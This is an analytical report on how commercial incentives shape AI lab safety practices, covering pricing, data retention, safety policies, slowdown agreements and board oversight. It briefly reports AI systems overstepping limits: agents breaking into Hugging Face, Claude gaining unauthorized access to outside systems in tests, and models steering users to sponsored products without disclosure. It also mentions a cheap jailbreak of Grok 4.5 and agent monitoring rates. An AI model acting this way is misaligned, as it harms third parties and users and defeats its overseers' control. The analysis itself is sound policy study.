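| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

Claude almost never suggested the lenders, so a model can follow instructions about sponsors and still refuse to promote something harmful. But Claude was the worst of the five models at disclosing sponsorship. A company that checked only whether its model promoted harmful products could miss that problem.

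Better instructions helped with many models, but not all. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to consider only the customer's interests, both usually recommended the sponsored flight more often than before, in many cases over 90% of the time. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers used only written instructions and did not test models trained to sell.

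Sponsored advice from a chatbot can change what real people choose. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarizes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants, in which a persuasive chatbot got many more people to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary placement in search results did. When participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead, those the chatbot had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep it, so there was no clear sign that they valued the books less.

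Users can protect themselves from some of this influence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated this kind of test on twelve models and found that a short request for a comparison table removed the bias toward sponsored products in all of them, except when the products were harmful. Someone who needs money urgently and asks a chatbot what to do has no reason to request a table of lenders, so in that situation the company has to provide the protection.

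## Whether business customers pay for safety

A company that buys AI for its staff can protect itself better than someone asking a chatbot about a loan. It can test several models on its own work, have lawyers read the terms, and switch to another supplier. If such buyers prefer safer models, the need for revenue should push labs toward safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued that it does.

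### Amodei's argument

Amodei and his six co-founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products. At Anthropic they soon found what he calls "synergies" between safety research and selling to companies. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he told Fortune. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarizes his reasoning that companies want models people can easily control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster. According to CIO Dive, he told a Washington audience that he didn't see safety "as being in conflict with having the best model."

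An agent that deletes files without being asked is a nuisance to the customer and a small example of the loss of control that worries safety researchers. A training method that prevents such deletions may also help prevent more serious loss of control.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that building reliable and secure AI is a shared responsibility and "that the market will reward it". But Wang and Soni report that the company also described the returns on its safety spending as unclear. It called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between compute, expensive staff and safety. Yeni Şafak quotes its warning that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints".

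Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so these warnings don't show that safety loses money. They also have a reason to present their principles as profitable. thezvi thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to look like a normal company. The prospectus does not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, so investors can't calculate the return on that spending.

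Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, describes safety as a "veneer" that Anthropic used to market itself. She says the company worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about ordinary chatbot errors. If she is right, Anthropic has neglected the kind of safety that customers have most reason to pay for.

### What a buyer can see and price

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to process 10,000 claims a month, and each mistake costs $50 to correct. A model that gets 2% of claims wrong instead of 3% saves the insurer $5,000 a month, so it is worth up to 50 cents more per claim. The insurer can measure this difference in a trial of a few weeks. It also has good reason to pay for protection against leaks of its customers' data and against agents that exceed their instructions inside its systems, because it would bear most of the cost of either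 failure.

Rare failures are much harder to price. Imagine that one model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks and another does so once in 20,000. If the insurer tries each on 10,000 tasks, there is a 55% chance that it sees no such failure from either. After n tasks without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about

3 ÷ n

After 10,000 tasks, that limit is 3 in 10,000, which is six times the worse model's true rate. To learn more, the buyer has to trust the developer's system card or outside evaluators.

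Even a buyer who knew the exact risk might not pay to reduce it. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $2 billion. The expected harm is $20,000 a year. But a company worth $50 million can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $500 a year, even if a court holds it fully responsible. It would have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Tsoy's finding that competing businesses invest heavily in safety applies to errors they pay for themselves, so it offers little reassurance about accidents whose costs fall mostly on others.

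It is also unclear whether a court would hold the buyer responsible. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic warned that customers might sue it over damage caused by agents that those customers had set up or supervised, and that the law on automated decisions remains unsettled. The possible harms include injuries and the release of hazardous substances. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that models could get into third parties' systems against the user's original intent. Those third parties are not part of the sales contract, so the lab and its customer have little reason to consider their losses unless the law makes one of them pay.

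### Charging by use

Anthropic calls its pricing "pay-for-intelligence" and expects usage to bring in the substantial majority of its revenue for the foreseeable future, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Charging for usage makes long jobs very valuable to a lab. At OpenAI's October prices for GPT-6.1 Sol, a short answer with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs about 1 cent. A job with ten million input tokens and one million output tokens costs $30, about the same as 3,300 short answers.

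Labs also sell more when agents work independently. An engineer who has to approve every step can perhaps keep one agent busy, but one who checks only the finished work might run ten. If the lab earns $30 from each agent in that time, ten agents bring in $300. A safeguard that makes agents stop and ask for permission would reduce that income, and most customers would dislike the wait.

Longer jobs give an agent more chances to do something wrong. If p is the chance that any one decision is bad, the chance of at least one bad decision in n is

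1 − (1 − p)^n

Anthropic's monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by its internal agents in August 2026. At that rate, a job with 100 decisions has a 0.2% chance of including a blocked action, and a job with 5,000 has a 10% chance. Across ten jobs of 5,000 decisions, the chance of at least one blocked action is about 65%. These estimates are rough, because some of the blocks must be false alarms and decisions within a job aren't independent. Still, an error rate that is fine for a chatbot may be too high for an agent that works overnight.

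Anthropic expects to sell much more of this kind of work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reports that the company foresees AI that runs for weeks with hardly any human intervention and controls laboratory equipment and robots. A mistake by such a system could be harder to undo than a bad line of code.

Usage pricing also gives customers a reason to supervise agents closely, since they pay for every hour an agent wastes. The lab has a weaker incentive to prevent mistakes, because it bills for both the mistakes and the work of fixing them. Tsoy found that a supplier charging by the token invests less in safety than one charging a fixed fee. Customers' main protection is that they can leave with little notice, but this only works for faults they detect.

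### Coding ability or safety?

Anthropic's commercial success seems at first to support Amodei. Its revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, reaching $11.6 billion. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was about $6.7 billion, an estimate based on its reported growth of about 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter. The gap is too large to be explained by differences in the companies' accounting.

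Axios credits the lead largely to Anthropic's early focus on business customers. But those customers may have come for a good coding agent and cared little about the safety research behind it. Anthropic's own description of how it wins them suggests this. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), it told investors that people who have experienced "Claude's value firsthand" become advocates at work, and use then spreads to their teams and the whole organization. Programmers who recommend Claude to colleagues have probably noticed that it writes good code, but far fewer will have read its system card.

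The summer of 2026 provided a rough test of whether business buyers place a high value on a supplier's safety record. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, yet OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% that quarter, slightly faster than Anthropic's. When GPT-6 came out in September, OpenAI's share of business spending on the two companies through OpenRouter rose to nearly 60%. Buyers who could easily switch seem to have moved toward OpenAI because it had the more exciting model, despite its worse recent safety record.

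This test has weaknesses. OpenAI's total includes ordinary subscribers, and OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch models. The break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so a buyer could reasonably see it as weak evidence about the product on sale. A bank that spends a year approving a supplier may react more slowly, or more strongly. But if safety were a main reason for buying, we would expect some sign of it in these figures.

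There is clearer evidence that business customers respond to price. Yeni Şafak reports that open models, which companies can run without any supplier watching for misuse, handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel's gateway in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September, after OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July.

Surveys suggest that businesses also worry about whether the service will stay available. The software company Zapier polled 500 American executives and found that 47% of businesses would stop working properly if their main AI supplier switched off its service, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026).

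The evidence fits a weaker version of Amodei's claim. Businesses probably rule out suppliers that leak data or make too many mistakes, then choose among the rest mostly by ability and price. Safety work that keeps a lab from being ruled out pays for itself, and any further safety work has to depend on the lab's principles, the law or fear of an accident.

### Fable 5 and the customers' data

Claude Fable 5 is a test case for safeguards that protect the public but burden customers. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026 with a requirement that the company keep every prompt and answer for 30 days on every platform, and for up to two years if its software flagged a violation. Anthropic wanted the records so it could spot new kinds of cyberattack, which may be visible only across many conversations. It promised not to train models on the records.

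Many companies were used to suppliers keeping none of their data. Anthropic predicted that the rule would "be unpopular" and put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. A day after the launch, The Verge reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms, according to NDTV's *Microsoft Restricts Staff's Use Of Claude Fable 5 Over Data Concerns*.

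Competitors did not follow Anthropic's data retention rule. In August OpenAI announced that it would offer zero data retention, and less than a month later Anthropic said it was working on a replacement for its rule, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic cited strong objections from customers and had spent hundreds of hours working with them on the replacement.

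Anthropic released an early version of its zero data retention option on 23 November, four days after its shares began trading. According to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, customers must still keep the records for 30 days, but in their own cloud storage and with their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the records for about 15 minutes. If it finds signs of a sophisticated attack, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can see the conversations and decide how to respond.

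For a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password, this may work nearly as well as the old rule. It is weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the alert then goes to the culprit. Anthropic could presumably still close the account, but it couldn't read the evidence first. Its staff also can't search past conversations for attacks the software doesn't yet recognize.

In this case, the influence of customers and a rival on a safeguard is well documented. Their pressure led Anthropic to invent a less intrusive form of monitoring, which was a better outcome than dropping the rule. It is unknown whether the new system catches as many attacks.

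The retention terms probably had only a modest effect on sales. International Business Times' *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground* cites spending data from 70,000 companies that use the payments firm Ramp. More than two months after launch, Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of their spending on Anthropic's tools. Analysts and investors mainly attributed this to its high price and to cheaper models that could do most everyday work. thezvi, by contrast, lists the retention terms among the reasons for Anthropic's slow third quarter.

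If the 11% applied to all of Anthropic's revenue, Fable 5 brought in about $1.9 billion that quarter. If the terms had deterred customers who would have made up a fifth of the model's potential sales, the loss would be about $0.5 billion, or less than 3% of the company's revenue. The loss would be smaller if some of those customers bought Opus, which was exempt from the rule.

Fable 5's other safeguards bar its use in risky areas such as cybersecurity and send some requests to a weaker model instead. A security firm doing legitimate work may therefore pay for Anthropic's best model and get an answer from a weaker one. To address this, Anthropic sells the same model in two versions. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has safeguards suited to security and biology work and goes only to approved customers. This lets the company recover some of the sales it would otherwise lose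 because of its filters, but also gives it a financial reason to approve more customers.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for certain purposes. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Department of Defense labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. Anthropic told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses" as a result, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

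The direct losses were small. Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which would be under $350 million of the $35 billion it took in over the twelve months to September. Thirty-five customers spending $10 million each could replace all of that revenue, and Anthropic already had about 250 customers of that size or larger. The total loss may have been bigger, since the 1% excludes contracts Anthropic might have won later and orders from defense contractors that now have a reason to avoid it.

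The refusal did not drive business customers away. Anthropic's sales grew fastest in February, and the number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 a year later. Some of these customers may have admired the refusal, but Claude's coding agent was taking off at the same time, which is enough to explain the growth. The figures show that Anthropic could act on its principles and still grow, but not that doing so increased its sales.

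A conflict with the government can still cost a company more than its sales to the government. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, citing national security. According to Jan Karstens, a technology executive quoted by ITPro, Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. Customers who had planned for such a loss hardly noticed, but the others had to scramble. In *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) identified the government's ability to shut the product down as the difficulty for investors.

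The order was not officially a punishment for Anthropic's opinions, but the company told investors that its positions on safety could expose it to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It said it would keep speaking out anyway, and it is still fighting the Pentagon's label in court. A supplier with strong principles could therefore be less dependable for a buyer whose business depends on Claude.

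### A few large customers

Refusing the Pentagon put little of Anthropic's revenue at risk. The company's five largest customers brought in about $8.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, an average of 5% of its revenue each. Losing one of them would cost it at least five times as much revenue as losing all government business. Anthropic depends less on single buyers than in 2025, when two customers accounted for 12% each, but a request from any of the top five to relax a safeguard would be a harder test of its principles.

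The New Republic reports that Anthropic's two largest customers are widely believed to be Microsoft and SpaceX. Microsoft also supplies Anthropic with compute and resells its models, so its doubts about Fable 5's terms carried more weight than an ordinary customer's. SpaceX, which owns a competing lab, can end its compute contract with Anthropic with 90 days' notice, and PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion. A customer with that much power over Anthropic could bargain for stronger or weaker safeguards.

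OpenAI is now pursuing the same buyers. During 2026 it shelved erotica, moved toward products for businesses and began planning models for cybersecurity. Some of this should make its models safer, because companies have little use for a flattering chatbot and good reason to reject an agent that goes beyond its task, as the canceled GPT-6.1 Astra did.

But business customers also want privacy, including from their supplier. Metz reports that OpenAI has begun early tests of "private inference", which would hide a customer's prompts and the model's answers from OpenAI even while its computers process them. A law firm would have good reason to want this, but so would a criminal posing as a law firm. Unless OpenAI can build automatic checks into the hidden process, it could end up selling its most capable models without being able to see how customers use them.

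## Safety pledges and agreements that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced its data retention rule for Fable 5 after customers objected and OpenAI offered easier terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also prepared for this kind of pressure in their safety frameworks, with rules that let a competitor's carelessness affect their own precautions.

### How rivals enter the rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model with High capability makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and one with Critical capability opens a new route. If a competitor develops or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards in the same area. OpenAI must first confirm what the competitor did and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its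 safeguards must also stay stronger than the competitor's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics quickly objected to this clause. Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly, because its safety group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it judges the safeguards for a launch. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore count in favor of a launch even if OpenAI has not formally used the clause or met its conditions.

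In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). It began rewriting the framework in August, saying most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The rewrite could tighten, loosen or remove the clause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy always had an exception, however, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the policy researchers Williams and Freund, describes how it widened. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do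 so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do, but security strong enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry.

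The policy also contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or seem likely to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Under the third commitment, when a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay a release.

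None of these commitments applies when a rival is close behind and careless, although that is when a lab has the strongest reason to hurry. In other cases, Anthropic promises only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. A single careless lab with a capable enough model could also release Anthropic from its duty to match the careful labs. Safeguards already differ widely between labs. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reported in the summer of 2026 that the research group FAR.AI could trick Grok 4.5, made by xAI (also known as SpaceXAI), into helping with a cyberattack or weapons for about $60. Cheap attacks did not work on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

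Google DeepMind compares itself with careless rivals as part of its normal procedure, so its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no special clause for them. When it decides whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it looks at other public models. If these are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. It also warns that some precautions protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

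Google DeepMind does not list this comparison with rivals among its criteria for releasing models that can automate AI research. The omission seems right, because an agent that escapes its developer's control is a new danger however careless other labs are, whereas a criminal who already gets help from one chatbot gains little from a second. OpenAI's broader clause also covers AI self-improvement, where a rival's carelessness is a much weaker excuse.

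| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When rivals affect the decision | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic finds that AI poses a high risk industry-wide, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it | Google DeepMind judges whether a model's risk of misuse is acceptable |
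| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, after a recommendation from an internal safety group | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the comparison plays a major role | Internal governance bodies that the company does not name |
| What the company must disclose | That it has made an adjustment, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's | How it compares with competitors, how this affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to encourage regulation | Nothing specific about the comparison |

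The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic has to explain the most in public, though it can redact parts of its reports. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, criticizes Google DeepMind for its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgment.

### A promise that Anthropic dropped

A company that can rewrite its safety policy doesn't need an escape clause. In 2023 Anthropic divided its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". Under that promise, it would have known what ASL-4 required before it had a model waiting for release.

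Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the same day in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that the company had not kept its promise to define ASL-4. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's current policy, the company had already dropped that promise on 31 March. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into levels, so defining the next level in advance would add unnecessary complexity.

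An Anthropic spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later said that its current policy described the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered specific tests to warn that a model was approaching those capabilities. The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, because the board must approve changes after consulting the Trust.

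There is no record that Anthropic dropped the promise in order to launch Opus sooner. It gave a technical reason for the change, and it applied the ASL-3 protections before it was sure the model needed them. Still, the change saved it work just before a major launch. The change was also easy to miss, because it did not appear in the main list of versions on Anthropic's website, and readers had to open a marked-up copy of the policy to find it.

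### The argument over conditional promises

Anthropic defends its new policy mainly by arguing that a careful lab can do harm by stopping alone. If others continue, the company argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

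The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving is more hopeful about labs acting alone. In a post quoted by Transformer, he wrote that each lab has a "unilateral slowdown button" that also slows the others. Gan's model partly supports both sides, because in it rivals slow down when one lab holds back, but only part of the way.

Williams and Freund add that strict promises can make a company less honest about danger. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have had to pause or pay for very expensive safeguards, so it had a reason not to declare it. Now it can admit that a risk is high and still continue. They disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought its new public risk reports were valuable.

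The strongest objection to these pledges is that every company can use a rival's weak safeguards to excuse its own. Suppose three labs sell equally capable models, and criminals need only one with weak safeguards. The chance of a disaster is 10% if any of the three is careless, and 1% if all are careful. When all three are careless, each can truthfully say that improving its own safeguards alone would not reduce the risk, even though together they could reduce it by nine percentage points. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless rival would keep it from becoming the worst of the three, but would still let it weaken its safeguards most of the way to that rival's level.

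A lab that broke a clear promise to pause would also face a scandal, whereas one that made a conditional promise and published a long report explaining why it was continuing probably would not. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that Anthropic has largely replaced hard barriers to release with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Anthropic also changed its policy before it had to. It acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it stops alone while careless competitors continue, "has not yet arisen".

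OpenAI has since shown that a leading lab can slow down on its own for a few weeks. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading lab had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI's revenue still grew quickly that quarter.

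Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause because it believed its guardrails prevented such misbehavior, according to Axios. But only weeks earlier, it had disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding, since it had told Claude that the test environment had no internet connection when it did.

### Attempts to slow everyone

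If acting alone achieves too little, labs need a way to slow down together. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes what this would take. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Verification would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if such a system existed and the other leading developers did the same.

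In late July, more than a thousand people who work at frontier labs, including top executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement on the pace of AI development. Transformer reports that they warned of AI developing faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, which placed little burden on them because it did not require anyone to use those tools.

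Anthropic has evidently kept releasing models at a normal pace while publicly supporting slower development. It released Fable 5 in June, five days after *When AI builds itself* appeared, and Opus 5.5 in September, about ten days after Amodei's essay in favor of pacing. Neither launch broke a promise, because Anthropic had offered to slow down only if others did. In thezvi's similar reading of the company's prospectus, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but considers the rest of pacing a job for the whole industry.

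On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to audits and four layers of safety controls, but contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. A company that failed an audit might still suffer embarrassment.

The audits could still make conditional promises more useful. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply. If auditors shared enough of their findings, Anthropic might be able to establish that its rivals were careful, and it would then have to match them. The audits could also give OpenAI the evidence it needs to lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival. But they would cover only some competitors, because no Chinese developer signed the Accord.

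Altman and Brockman proposed something closer to a speed limit on 30 November. Labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the n tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

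(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Labs could agree not to go below a certain perplexity on a shared set of texts until they had stronger safeguards. Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. That could backfire, because employees at both companies already worry that reinforcement learning teaches models to cheat.

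Brockman made this proposal three days before telling OpenAI's staff that revenue was the company's north star. The two positions are partly compatible, because a limit that binds every lab would not send OpenAI's customers to a faster rival. But OpenAI has forecast more than $280 billion in revenue for 2030, and slower progress could make that figure much harder to reach.

### The antitrust problem

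An agreement between labs to slow down could break antitrust law, which prohibits deals between competitors that unreasonably restrain competition. Companies that jointly hold back better products can harm customers much as price fixing does. In July Altman said he was looking for a way to pace AI that would not feel like "collusion among the frontier labs", as quoted by Transformer. He also wanted to avoid the appearance of regulatory capture, in which companies use regulation to protect themselves.

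On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Plaintiffs in such cases generally need evidence of an actual agreement, and similar public statements are not enough by themselves. It may also be hard to show that the labs held anything back, because OpenAI launched GPT-6 that month and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 four days after the subscribers sued.

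Even a weak lawsuit can make companies more cautious about what they discuss. Labs can probably exchange methods for detecting misuse without much legal risk. Jointly deciding when to release their models would be much riskier, though it would also do more to slow the race. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

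Conditional promises avoid part of the problem, because a lab can announce how it would respond to safer rivals without making an agreement with them. But the subscribers based their case on public statements, so lawyers may now advise against some conditional promises too. A law that applied to every lab would carry less legal risk for the companies, because none of them would need to make a deal with a competitor.

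### Do calls for a slowdown raise a company's value?

Some critics think Anthropic calls for a slowdown because it is good for business. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in late May and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public on 1 June. *When AI builds itself* appeared three days later. By warning that AI might soon build its own successors, Anthropic also told investors how advanced its technology was.

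Altman had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, argued that the company wanted rules that would suppress cheaper open models. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, questioned whether it was trying to freeze the market to protect its position.

The timing fits this theory but has other explanations. Anthropic had been publishing safety promises since 2023, and its investors agreed to the $965 billion valuation before the June report came out. The report also went less far than Fudan University's description suggests. It argued that the world should have the option of a pause, but it did not urge labs to stop immediately. The call therefore required little of Anthropic, which lends some support to the critics.

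Thezvi found that Anthropic's prospectus played down the dangers of AI. If the company believed that talk of a slowdown attracted investors, it should have emphasized that talk in the document. Anthropic instead told investors that its core plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. In June, it had said that the world should be able to pause this same process.

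If all labs paused, Anthropic's customers would have no newer models to switch to, so the company could keep much of its revenue while spending less on training. That gives some support to Mueller's suspicion. But Anthropic needs about three times its present revenue to pay for its compute contracts, and it would struggle to grow that much by selling the same models. Investors who valued it at nearly $1 trillion were paying mostly for growth, so a long pause would probably lower its value.

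Valuation also poorly explains why OpenAI changed its position. In early June it argued that elected governments should decide the pace of AI development. By the end of July it had endorsed the statement on pacing, even though it was behind Anthropic in revenue and had less to gain from freezing the market. The obvious event in between was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents.

The critics' theory explains conditional calls for a slowdown better than it explains a real one. A lab can improve its reputation by offering to pause if everyone else does, and it gives up almost nothing until its rivals accept. A binding limit would test its motives better, because a lab in the lead might have to keep a finished model off the market while its compute bills came due.

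## Who can delay or stop a release: boards, shareholders, courts and regulators

Companies write their own safety pledges, and their executives usually decide whether a new model meets them. But directors can refuse to approve a launch, judges can order a company to change how it tests, and governments can force a model off the market. Whether they resist commercial pressure depends on what they have to consider, how much they know about the models, and whether they are willing to use their power.

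### OpenAI's safety committee

The nonprofit that started OpenAI, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI had planned to end this control but dropped the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

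The two attorneys general set conditions before they let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025. In an unusual condition, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". If a month of extra testing would cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales, the directors are not supposed to count that as a reason to launch.

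A director could still argue that a quick launch serves the mission because OpenAI needs the revenue to stay among the leading labs. The rule's scope is also unclear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers the restructuring a loss for the public, points out that OpenAI has never said publicly what it counts as a safety and security issue. Releasing a model that can break into banks surely is one, but the company might treat how flattering to make a chatbot as an ordinary product decision, in which directors are allowed to consider revenue.

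The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require fixes or halt a release, even when a model is within the limits of OpenAI's safety framework. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the same information as its directors.

In May 2026 Kolter testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions before final reviews had held up other models too. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best evidence that directors at a leading lab have slowed releases, but OpenAI has not revealed which models were late, why, or by how much.

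### What OpenAI's directors know

In November 2023 an earlier OpenAI board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable shares campaigned for his return. He was back in five days, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run the company against the wishes of its investors and employees.

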